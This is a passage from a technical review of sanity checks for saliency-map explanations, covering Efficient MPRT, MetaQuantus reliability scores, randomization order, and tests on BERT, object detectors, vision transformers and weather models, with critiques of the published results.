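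$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 if all scores fall into one bin and $\log B$ if every bin holds the same number. With $e$ the trained network's map and $\hat e$ the random network's, the test score is the relative rise in entropy:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive score is a good result. The experiments used 100 bins, but this example uses four bins and an eight-pixel map to illustrate the score. Suppose the trained network's map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4). Each bin is one unit wide, and the bins hold 6, 1, 0 and 1 pixels, so the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.74.

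| Map from the random network | Pixels per bin | Entropy | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| (4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 6, 1, 0, 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 7, 0, 0, 1 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The map (4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) highlights the opposite end of the image, yet it scores 0, the same as a map that did not change. The histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are, so Efficient MPRT can miss a complete change in the explanation.

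The test's main advantage is that pure noise scores about 0, because two maps of random numbers from the same distribution have nearly the same histogram. With SSIM, pure noise gets almost the best possible result.

Dividing by $\xi(e)$ favours methods whose maps are already sharp on the trained network. The highest possible score is $\log B/\xi(e) - 1$. With 100 bins, a method whose trained map has an entropy of 3 cannot score above 0.54, while one with an entropy of 1.5 can reach 2.07. The division therefore lets a method gain from sharpness that has nothing to do with the weights, although Hedström and colleagues defend it as a way to make methods comparable. Cubing every score in the example leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but raises the result for (1, 0, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1) from 0.88 to 0.95.

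A single extreme pixel can also have a large effect. If the bins split the range from a map's lowest score to its highest equally, as in the example, one outlier pushes all the other pixels into the lowest bin.

### Should a good map's entropy rise?

Hedström and colleagues reasoned that a random network spreads its probabilities over many classes, so its explanations should contain less information and have higher entropy. They tracked the entropy of the network's class probabilities and of the maps. For every method, the entropy of the maps failed to follow that of the class probabilities, and it stayed below the entropy of a random map even when every layer was random. They concluded that all the methods perform poorly in absolute terms, and pointed out that a network has far more parameters than a map has scores.

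The results could equally mean that the expectation is wrong. No theorem connects how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over 1,000 classes with how evenly a map spreads its scores over 100 bins. A correct gradient map of a linear model lists the weights, and random weights need not fill the bins more evenly than trained ones. In the *ConwayNet* experiments, which used a different measure of focus, training made the maps of some networks less focused.

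### Randomizing from the input upward

Binder and colleagues' theorem about strong activations gave testers a new reason to use the bottom-up cascade. The theorem assumes a trained lower layer, and randomizing the first layer breaks that assumption because the trained layers above no longer receive the features they learned to respond to. Binder and colleagues wrote only that this order could behave differently, and Hedström and colleagues tested it.

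They compared the two orders on ImageNet with VGG-16 and ResNet18. Randomizing a single layer at either end cut the accuracy to about 0.001, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The maps behaved differently:

| | From the output down | From the input up |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one random layer | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| SSIM with the original map | falls slowly | falls faster, for every method |
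| Guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule | almost unaffected | clearly affected |
| Gaps between methods | large | smaller |

The ranking of the methods changed only slightly with the order. Hedström and colleagues suspect that noise in the maps still affected the results.

To find out why maps change more when layers are randomized from the bottom up, they used LRP-ε to explain the output of a middle layer and of the final layer. Randomizing the network's first layer changed both explanations, whereas randomizing its last layer changed only the explanation of the final output, and changed it less. Part of this result was guaranteed, since the output of a middle layer cannot depend on the layers above it.

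Bottom-up randomization only partly resolves the objection about trained activations. The theorem also applies to a random first layer, with pixels in place of activations, so the strongest pixel values are still likely to dominate. This may partly explain Cao and Wu's finding that untrained networks respond to objects.

A more serious problem is that the bottom-up order makes the test easy for guided backpropagation. Its maps change as soon as the first layer is random, before the cascade reaches the layers that choose the class, which the method largely ignores. The accuracy figures also weaken the excuse for the top-down result, because the network's answers are no better than chance once the last layer is random. A map that explains the answer should then change, even if strong activations survive in the lower layers.

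Randomizing each layer by itself avoids having to choose an order. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) proposes a masking method that explains how far apart a network places two images, and runs all three versions of the test on a picture of a bee compared with one of a fly. At the fourth step, the rank correlation was 0.02 from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up, which suggests that the method is sensitive to the weights. With only the fourth layer randomized, however, it was 0.92, so the map hardly depended on that layer, and neither cascade revealed this. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, but it shows why a cascade cannot replace single-layer tests.

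### How the rankings changed

For the main comparison, Hedström and colleagues used 300 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet18. They also used 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network that reached 98.14% accuracy on MNIST and 87.44% on Fashion MNIST. The ten methods included signed and unsigned gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and two versions of LRP. As a control, they added a method that returned random numbers.

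Efficient MPRT ranked the methods very differently from the original test, and no method was best on every combination of data and network. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. The random numbers always scored lower than under the original test, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each ranked below them in some settings, by small margins.

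The entropy of guided backpropagation's maps probably rises because randomization restores the background. Nie and colleagues showed that these maps leave out parts of the background on a trained VGG-16 but not on a random one. A map with a blank background has many scores near zero and therefore low entropy. The maps do depend on the weights, but on those of the lower layers. Efficient MPRT randomizes all the layers at once, so it cannot show whether a map depends on the layers that distinguish a cat from a dog.

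### Measuring the reliability of the test

Researchers rarely have correct explanations to check a test of explanations against, but they can check whether the test gives consistent results. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a framework that disturbs the images or the network's weights and measures how a test's scores respond. A reliable test's scores should stay stable under minor disturbances, which leave the predicted class unchanged, and change under disruptive ones, which alter it. For example, the minor disturbance of the weights multiplies each weight by a random number very close to 1.

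MetaQuantus combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Score stability: the average p-value of a statistical test (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) that compares the scores before and after a minor disturbance. A high p-value means that the scores hardly differ.
- Score reaction: 1 minus the same p-value for a disruptive disturbance.
- Rank stability: the share of saliency methods that keep their rank after a minor disturbance.
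- Rank reaction: the share of cases in which a method scores worse after a disruptive disturbance.

If three methods score 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66, their ranks are 2, 1 and 3. If noise raises the first score to 0.87, the ranks become 1, 2 and 3. Only one method keeps its rank, so rank stability is one third. The meta-consistency score is the average of the four numbers, and a perfect score is 1.

In practice, a test cannot score 1. If a minor disturbance has no systematic effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5. In the ImageNet results of Hedström and colleagues, 16 of the 20 values for score stability were between 0.39 and 0.59. A test that did everything else perfectly would therefore score about 0.875. A test that always returned the same number would score 0.5, because it would get the maximum for stability and zero for reaction. A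 test that returned random numbers would also score about 0.5 when ranking two methods, and slightly less when ranking more.

The original parameter test did well by this standard, averaging 0.697 on ImageNet. The best of ten tests, a faithfulness test called pixel-flipping, averaged 0.698. Hedström and colleagues later scored the original and both repaired versions on four groups of two to five saliency methods. The table gives the averages over the groups.

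| Data and network | Original | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.572 | 0.592 | 0.675 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.628 | 0.637 | 0.661 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.640 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.610 |

In each of the 16 combinations of data, network and group, at least one repaired version beat the original. Most of the gain came from Efficient MPRT on the small LeNets. On ImageNet, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.625 and the original 0.623. Many of the differences were smaller than the standard deviations, which were as high as 0.119. For ResNet18 and a group of three methods, Efficient MPRT scored 0.709 and the original 0.691 in the main results, but a chart in the supplement shows the original ahead, with 0.705 to 0.700.

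The comparison also leaves out the layer-by-layer results that distinguish the original test. MetaQuantus needs one number per image, so Hedström and colleagues used only the similarity after full randomization for the original test and for Smooth MPRT. Both layer orders end at the same fully random network, so these figures don't measure the reliability of either cascade. Hedström and colleagues call for more experiments on the bottom-up order.

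Reliability is also different from validity, as the MetaQuantus paper stresses. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is consistent but wrong. Efficient MPRT could react consistently to disturbances and still score maps on their sharpness rather than their dependence on the weights. Three of the four researchers behind the repairs had also helped develop MetaQuantus, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. Anyone attempting it should check the software version, because release 0.5.1 of Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab's *Quantus* fixed bugs in Efficient MPRT.

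### Other variants, 2024 to 2026

Some researchers changed what the test measures. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses insertion and deletion scores, which record how a network's output changes as pixels are added or removed in the order of importance given by the map. As randomization moved from the output of a ResNet34 toward its input, the scores for DeepLIFT maps generally got worse. This is evidence about the maps only if the scores are computed with the trained network, since any map would score poorly on a random one.

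*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten random layers and scores the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps. The absolute value helps with methods such as LRP-α1β0, whose maps sometimes only reverse sign, because a reversed map counts as unchanged. But unrelated noise still gets the best score. Randomizing a fixed number of layers also makes networks of different sizes hard to compare, since ten layers are more than half of an 18-layer network but only a fifteenth of a 152-layer one.

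*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recasts the comparison as a statistical hypothesis test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis lacked a statistical correction. The paper proposes to treat a finding about a trained network as real only if the same analysis does not produce it on randomized networks. In the usual form of such a test, a researcher analyses $R$ random networks, counts the number $k$ whose result is at least as strong as the trained network's, and computes

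$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+R}$$

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. For saliency maps, the result could be the share of a map's total score on a diseased area of an X-ray. The test would supply the threshold that the 2018 test lacked and account for differences between random networks. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, because a useful explanation should also help predict how the network responds to interventions.

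Besides full randomization, the paper suggests controls such as partly trained networks and networks with a single random block. A single random block suits saliency maps well because the tester can place it where the network determines the class. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports a similar check that randomized only the three fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16. SplitLRP was almost completely insensitive to this change, with a rank correlation that stayed at about 1.00, and the maps became more stable the deeper in the network the method made its split.

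## Tests on text, object detection, transformers and weather models, 2021 to 2026

Most work on the parameter test, original or repaired, used networks that give a photograph a single label. Two explanations for failed tests depend on that setting. A saliency method can redraw the photograph's outlines, and guided backpropagation can filter the backward signals through a convolutional network's ReLUs. Text has no outlines, many newer networks have no ReLUs, and a detector or weather model produces thousands of numbers instead of one label. Tests in these settings help separate the effects of the saliency method from those of the network or the data.

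### Text: scores for words instead of pixels

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascade on Inception, which classifies photographs, and on BERT, a language network they had fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They focused on integrated gradients, with and without the input multiplier, and randomized each layer's weights ten times.

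| | Photographs, Inception | Sentences, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| By eye, with the multiplier | the object stays visible | scores look arbitrary at once |
| By eye, without it | looks random from the third layer | scores look arbitrary at once |
| Main similarity measure | SSIM, almost twice as high with the multiplier | cosine, median near 0 either way |
| Signed rank correlation | near 0 either way | median near 0 either way, more spread |

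The multiplier matters less for text because of how the scores are added up. BERT represents each token, a word or part of a word, by an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number in the list, and the tester adds these scores to get one for the token. With embedding $e_t$, baseline $e'_t$ and average gradient $g_t$, the score is

$$s_t = \sum_d (e_{t,d}-e'_{t,d})\,g_{t,d}$$

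If the gradients are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score has standard deviation $\sigma\,\|e_t-e'_t\|$, so the input affects it only through one length per token. Pixels range from black to white, but embeddings tend to have similar lengths. If these lengths vary by about 10%, the formula for the correlation between the logarithms of two random networks' absolute scores gives about 0.01, so the maps are almost uncorrelated even when signs are ignored. Kokhlikyan and colleagues similarly explain that the multiplier varies little and that positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

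They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Their results support this only in part, because they used SSIM for one and cosine similarity for the other. Signed rank correlation, which they computed for both, drops to about zero in both cases. The real difference is that a person can still see the object in a photograph's map after randomization. The scores for text are also noisier, since a sentence has few tokens. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of $n$ items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven tokens.

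The label test gave the same contrast between images and text. On MNIST, the digit again stayed visible after training on shuffled labels, but only with the multiplier. Without it, the maps looked random. For sentences, the explanations from the networks trained on true and shuffled labels looked quite different.

### What smoother activations changed

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, which checks whether the scores $\Phi$ predict how the output changes when the input changes by $I$:

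$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi(x) - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. With the multiplier, Inception's average infidelity was 2.8 before randomization, 0.06 with a random output layer, and over 12 million once the cascade had reached the middle blocks. They suggest that random weights make the network less smooth, so the gradients become noisy and the integral inaccurate. The scale of the output probably also contributes, because infidelity is a squared error and grows with the logits.

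As a remedy, they replaced each ReLU with Softplus, $\log(1+e^y)$, and max pooling with LogSumExp, $\log\sum_i e^{y_i}$. These smooth approximations substantially reduced infidelity, so the scores describe the network's output more accurately. The randomization test was not repeated with the smoother functions, so it is unknown whether the swap makes the maps depend more on the weights. The swap also changes the network, since standard Softplus returns 0.69 at zero, where a ReLU returns 0.

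### Object detectors: one map for each number

For each object it finds, a detector returns a class score and four coordinates for the left, right, top and bottom edges of a box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* explains each of these numbers separately. For a detected person, for example, the backward pass can start from the "person" score or from the coordinate of the box's left edge. Each detection therefore has five maps, and a method could pass the test for the class score but fail it for the box coordinates.

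The study used three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, whereas SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0 do both in one step. The cascade randomized a growing share of the weights, starting at the last layers. Besides computing SSIM, the researchers inspected 15 detections and scored each combination of detector and method on six visual criteria, such as whether the random network's map looked like an edge drawing, showed artifacts or marked only the object in question. The highest possible score was 7.

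| Detector | Guided backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | The same with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The paper concludes that the detector matters more than the method. However, guided backpropagation gets a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs. With nothing to filter, the method becomes the plain gradient and loses its known weakness.

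Faster R-CNN's low scores are partly due to its architecture. With random weights, its guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern. The pattern's centre moved across the image as more layers were randomized, but SSIM stayed high because the texture was the same. The saliency method also affected the scores, since integrated gradients scored better on the same detector.

The paper is inconsistent about which pairs of detector and explanation method passed. According to its results section, every method passed on every detector because the maps changed in some way. According to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passed, since SSD512's maps still looked like edge drawings and Faster R-CNN's kept their checkerboard pattern. Both verdicts are based on the same maps and differ only in how much change they require. One of the six criteria is also easy to meet, because any change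 in the range of scores counts, and random weights of a different size can change that range without moving the highlights.

For the label test, the researchers chose a detector that was practical to retrain, an SSD with a VGG-16 base, and sonar images of underwater debris such as chains and drink cartons. They shuffled the classes and, because box coordinates are also labels, added random noise to the coordinates. They trained the detector until it reached 80% mean average precision, a standard measure for detectors, on its training images. All the methods passed. For some detections, though, the maps differed only in strength and texture, and the researchers recommend testing each class separately.

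### Vision transformers: randomizing attention blocks

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a token, then adds a classification token from which the last layer computes the logits. In every block, an attention step lets tokens exchange information:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three weight matrices turn the tokens into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, where $d$ is the length of a key. The queries and keys determine how much weight each token gives to the values of the others. A small network then processes each token separately. Skip connections add the input of each of these two steps to its output.

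A tester can randomize a whole transformer block or only its attention step. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) does the latter for DeiT-small, which has 12 blocks. The randomization starts at the top block and extends to the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth in turn, and the maps for the last block lose their structure, judging by eye from example images. This is an easy test for a map built from attention, because the map changes as soon as the tables that produce the attention weights are random. The test provides little information about the classifier, whose weights keep their trained values. Maps that should depend on the class are a harder case, and LeGrad did badly on this in the cattle-disease study.

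*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) redesigned the network so that it needs no separate saliency method. In the resulting Hindered Transformer, the classification token collects information from the patches, but attention does not mix the patches with one another. The logit is a sum of contributions from individual patches, with the constant terms spread evenly, and the map displays those contributions. The larger version classified 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer.

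When Jeanneret and colleagues randomized the classification layer, the absolute rank and Pearson correlations with the original map fell below 0.5. The correlations then levelled off as more layers were randomized. Jeanneret and colleagues take the low values as evidence that the map shows what the network uses.

This map is an exact breakdown of the logit and has no backward rule that could explain the plateau, yet it still somewhat resembles the original. Part of the resemblance could come from taking absolute values, since unrelated maps with 196 independent patches would still average about 0.06. The rest probably comes from the photograph and the architecture. This supports Binder and colleagues' argument that a sound method need not reach zero similarity.

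### Weather models: maps that go flat

A weather network predicts physical quantities for the whole globe. To explain a forecast, the user chooses one predicted number, such as the humidity over Zurich at a certain height, and the saliency map scores the earlier weather data used to predict it.

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, tested the gradient map, integrated gradients, RISE and ViT-CX on Microsoft's Aurora model. RISE here blurs random areas of the input, while ViT-CX blurs groups of places that the network represents similarly. They randomized all of Aurora's weights five times for each of three forecasts: humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific.

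| Method | Runs with a near-constant map | Pattern strength left, relative to the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 10 of 15 | 0.0007 |
| Integrated gradients | 15 of 15 | 0.00006 |
| RISE | 15 of 15 | 0.00006 |
| ViT-CX | 15 of 15 | 0.0002 |

All four methods pass, but mostly because of how the random model behaves. RISE and ViT-CX only record changes in the forecast, so a flat map from them means that the random model barely reacted to its weather input. Any method should then produce a flat map.

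The result is less conclusive for integrated gradients, which multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the input and a blurred copy. A random model with tiny gradients could make that difference image fainter without erasing it, and the image might reappear when the map is rescaled to full brightness, as most heatmaps are. A correlation would detect this, but Koprolin and colleagues report one only for the gradient map, where it averaged 0.009. They compare it with a baseline of spatial noise. Like the noise masks of 2018, this baseline gives the score of unrelated maps, not the similarity that comes from using the same weather data for both maps.

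The RISE test also needed a control for chance, because the method uses random masks and its maps vary between runs. Two runs on the same trained model had an average correlation of only 0.68 with 1,024 masks and 0.06 with 32. Low similarity between the maps of trained and random models is therefore weak evidence unless repeated runs on the same model produce similar maps.

### The input as a control

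Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, designed a fuller comparison. Their weather model is a graph neural network, in which information travels along links between points on a map. It receives two past states of the atmosphere, about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields, each field being one variable at one time. They randomized all its weights with five seeds and made four comparisons:

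| Compared | What a high similarity indicates |
|---|---|
| Trained model's map and random model's map | the map depends little on what the model learned |
| Maps of two random models | the architecture or the input fixes much of the map |
| Trained model's map and the input | the map repeats the input |
| Random model's map and the input | the method repeats the input whatever the weights are |

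If the maps from a trained model and a random model have a similarity of 0.4, the 2018 test can't show whether the method ignores the weights or both maps contain the same photograph. If each map also resembles the input, the shared input is the likely cause. If neither does, but the maps from two random models are very similar, the likely cause is the architecture.

The comparison between random models can also be used to detect a method that returns noise. Noise gets a nearly perfect result on the original test, but here its similarity is about zero for both trained and random pairs, so training makes no visible difference. The criterion can be too strict, because a good gradient method may also give unrelated maps for any two random models, leaving no difference to detect.

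Lucatelli and colleagues compared the maps using Pearson correlation. Each forecast depends mainly on nearby weather, so most scores are close to zero, and these shared near-zeros would have inflated a rank correlation. They also ranked the 166 fields by their share of the total absolute score and compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which counts how many pairs of items are in the same order. They did this for forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, for 50 random forecasts, and for the 50 with the largest errors, at most ten of them from any one family of variables.

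For integrated gradients, the trained model's maps resembled those of random models less than the random models' maps resembled one another, and the same was true of the rankings. Gradient times input did about as well. The random models probably agree because their architecture includes a direct connection that carries the variable being forecast from input to output, so even an untrained model would tend to highlight the target's own location.

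The maps had almost no correlation with the input, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Take a map that copies the input perfectly within a small region, covering a fraction $q$ of the data, and is zero elsewhere. If the data have mean 0 and the same variance everywhere, its correlation with the whole input is only

$$r = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q}\,\sqrt{1}} = \sqrt{q}$$

With 1% of the data, a perfect copy scores 0.1. Comparing the two only where the map is clearly non-zero would make the control stronger. Sign changes could also hide a copy, since random gradients reverse the sign of about half the scores.

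The rankings, which use absolute values, resembled a ranking of the fields by their size in the input. Lucatelli and colleagues removed the fields one at a time to check whether integrated gradients merely gave high scores to large values. The scores predicted the resulting changes in the forecast better than the fields' sizes did, so the maps contained information about the model that was not available from the input alone.

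### The same methods on different architectures

The weather studies each used one model, so they cannot separate the effect of the saliency method from that of the architecture. *Playing the network backward* allows a better comparison because it randomizes VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. On the fully random transformer, LRP-α2β1 kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with its original maps, more than any other method. Sixt and colleagues had already found the same rule insensitive to the later layers of convolutional networks. Because the weakness appears in both kinds of network, it seems to come from the rule rather than the architecture.

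On VGG-16, LRP-ε kept a correlation of 0.341. This rule is close to gradient times input, so some of the similarity probably comes from the input multiplier. Guided backpropagation's failure depends on the network as well as the method. Transformers such as ViT-B/16 use GELU, a smooth function, where older networks use ReLU, so an implementation that changes only the backward pass of ReLUs would return the plain gradient, as it did for EfficientDet-D0.

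The paper also compares the paths behind the maps, using a distance that is 0 for identical sets of paths and 1 for sets that share none. The distance rose sharply at the first randomized layer, even where the maps stayed similar, and across images it was nearly unrelated to map similarity. But it can be too sensitive to be useful. For the LRP version on VGG-16, two photographs of the same class had a distance of 1.000 even in the trained network, so a distance near 1 after randomization adds no information.

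*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compared 11 networks on X-rays and pet photographs. It found that pre-training on a larger dataset made maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently help them find the right region. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were tested both pre-trained and trained from scratch, but both transformers were pre-trained. Any difference between the transformers and the convolutional networks trained from scratch could therefore come from the architecture or the training.

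## How the tests changed the evaluation of explanations, 2018 to 2026

Within a year of the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, researchers were designing saliency methods to pass its tests. By 2026, papers on new methods often included a parameter randomization test, sometimes in an appendix, and a survey had put it on a reporting checklist. Researchers still disagreed about how to run the test and what passing it meant.

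### A method built to pass

Gupta and Arora computed gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 from MNIST for several labels, and the 3 was visible in every map. Many pixels had positive scores for more than one label, including pixels that a person would call irrelevant. Gupta and Arora suspected that these shared pixels remained in the maps after randomization, so they made the labels compete for each pixel.

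The competition needs scores that are comparable between labels. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by $\lambda$ multiplies every logit by $\lambda$, so $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

Each label's scores add up to its logit, though only roughly if the network has biases. For one photograph on VGG-19, the sum rose almost linearly with the logit.

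Suppose an image has five pixels and the network chooses "3" from three labels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for "3" | 5 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Scores for "5" | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Scores for "8" | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Map for "3" after competition | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The label "3" keeps pixels 1 and 5, where its score is the highest of any label, and pixel 3, where its score is negative and the lowest. It loses pixel 2, which contributes a quarter of the logit for "3" but an amount equal to the whole logit for "5".

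With random weights and $k$ labels, the chosen label keeps about $2/k$ of the pixels, which was one in five for the ten digits. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would keep about 300 of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph. Gupta and Arora's estimate of $1/k$ leaves out the negative scores.

The published pictures fit this estimate. With competition, the map of a bird on VGG-19 was almost blank when the top layer or any other single layer was randomized. Gradient times input showed the bird whichever layer was randomized. Adding competition to LRP on VGG-16 removed much, but not all, of the bird. Gupta and Arora gave no similarity scores for these results.

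They were less successful in explaining why a trained network's map survives the competition between labels. They argue that the predicted label's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so its scores tend to be larger. They also argue that each label concentrates its scores on few pixels, so that if each used 20% of them, two labels would compete for only 4%. But this calculation assumes that labels use pixels independently, and the MNIST maps they show overlap heavily. It also covers only two labels, while on ImageNet each pixel would be among the top 20% for about 200 of the 999 rival labels.

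A blank map is also weak evidence that the original scores depended on the weights. Suppose a method's maps for all labels were positive multiples of a single pattern, as they nearly are for the LRP rules that collapse. The label with the largest multiple would win every pixel and keep the whole pattern, and every other label would get a blank map. After the top layer was randomized, the original label would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the largest multiple. Its map would almost always be blank, so the method would pass even though the pattern never changed.

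### Testing the metrics

If a convincing map could be independent of the weights, the scores used to rank saliency methods needed checking too. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) took up this question in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, modelled on the 2018 paper. A metric here is a score for how accurately a map describes the network, such as the result of a faithfulness test. Proving a metric valid would require known correct maps, which were not available, so they tested whether metrics were at least reliable. They used three measures from psychological testing:

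- Inter-rater reliability treats each image as a judge and measures whether the judges rank the saliency methods in the same order.
- Inter-method reliability measures whether a metric's scores for different saliency methods rise and fall together across images.
- Internal consistency measures whether metrics meant to capture the same quality agree.

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that current metrics were unreliable for the network they tested. Sarpong and Commey summarize the results in stronger terms, writing that the method one metric ranked highest was often ranked last by another, and that some metrics depended strongly on settings their developers had not documented. Tomsett and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because a score depends on the network and the saliency method as well as the metric.

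They advised developers to compare each new metric with existing ones and to look for ways of tricking it. The parameter randomization test can itself be tricked, since random numbers get a nearly perfect score. They also warned against relying on a single metric, which weakens the common defence that a method failing the randomization test does well on one faithfulness score.

### Toolkits, surveys and checklists

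Software made the tests easier to run. Quantus, a toolkit that Hedström and colleagues described in 2023, includes the parameter test and its repaired versions, along with measures of faithfulness, localization and robustness. Sarpong and Commey recommend it for reproducible scores, and *Playing the network backward* used it for its main comparison of methods. If many groups use one program, a correction to it can reach all of them, whereas some later papers missed the correction to the 2018 guided backpropagation results. But users still choose which layers to randomize and which similarity measure to apply.

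Surveys reduced the results to a single word. Sarpong and Commey list published evidence on the parameter test for ten methods or families, of which seven pass, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet fail, and Grad-CAM is partial. The passes include gradient times input, although the bird stayed visible in Gupta and Arora's maps, and LRP-ε, which kept the highest unsigned rank correlation of any method on VGG-16 in *Playing the network backward*. Both passes are defensible if the tester keeps the signs, but Sarpong and Commey don't mention signs in the table. In a second table, they give LRP as a whole a pass, though some of its rules ignore the later layers. They warn that the results depend on the software, network and data, and therefore leave them out of their table of mathematical properties.

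Item eight of their reporting checklist is the outcome of at least one of the two randomization tests. They write that a method largely insensitive to the weights should not by itself support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

Their two worked examples contain little detail. The first, for a credit-risk model, reports a pass because the cosine similarity to the scores under random weights is below 0.1. But the model is an ensemble of decision trees, which has split points and leaf values instead of layers of weights, so a reader cannot tell what the tester randomized. The second reports only that integrated gradients on ResNet-50 passed under cascading randomization. It does not name the similarity measure, which makes the pass hard to interpret because the 2018 result for integrated gradients depended on the measure used.

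### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

Practice varies widely across six recent papers, though they are too few to represent the field. One, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), proposes a saliency method called FEI and includes the cascading randomization test in an appendix. The other five are from 2026.

| Paper | What became random | How it compared the maps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
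| *Beyond Output Faithfulness* | VGG-16, from the output down | by eye | one photograph |
| Angelakis | all parameters | four similarity measures | 28 images |
| *Playing the network backward* | convolutional and linear layers | unsigned rank correlation, HOG | 565 photographs |
| *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* | ten layers chosen at random | 1 minus the absolute correlation | 32 photographs for each of three seeds |
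| Koprolin and colleagues | all weights | mainly whether the map went flat | three forecasts, five random draws each |
| Lucatelli and colleagues | all weights | Pearson and Kendall correlations | about 100 forecasts, five random draws |

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* shows one photograph, of a sea lion. In its FEI map, the animal's overall shape vanished before the fine edges did, which the paper explains by saying that the lower layers still had their trained weights at that stage. It takes the gradual loss as support for FEI depending on learned weights and not on edges in the photograph. But a method that partly copied the photograph could also leave edges behind, and a single picture judged by eye is the kind of evidence the 2018 tests were meant to replace.

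*Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because structure from the photograph can survive top-down randomization and keep the score high, not because noise can lower it. The same structure can also raise the two measures the paper keeps. The paper's "full" randomization left the normalization layers and the transformer's query, key and value matrices as trained. On ViT-B/16, LRP-α2β1 kept a high rank correlation, which the paper reports as a failure of its own approach. Trained attention may explain some of that correlation.

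Its results also depend on how negative correlations are treated. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a correlation of −0.502 with its original maps. This is the best result in the group if lower is better, but the worst if the ideal is zero.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus based their conclusion about pre-training partly on gradient maps, which scored 0.848 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.998 for a pre-trained one. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, scored lowest on all eight networks they tested. Noise also raises this score, so differences in noise may explain part of the pattern.

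Another check shuffles the image's pixels instead of the network's weights and measures the distance between the saliency maps from before and after. For Grad-CAM, this distance was 0.000 on both transformers. Because the distance shrinks when the maps' values are smaller, the result could mean that the maps stayed the same or that all their values were tiny.

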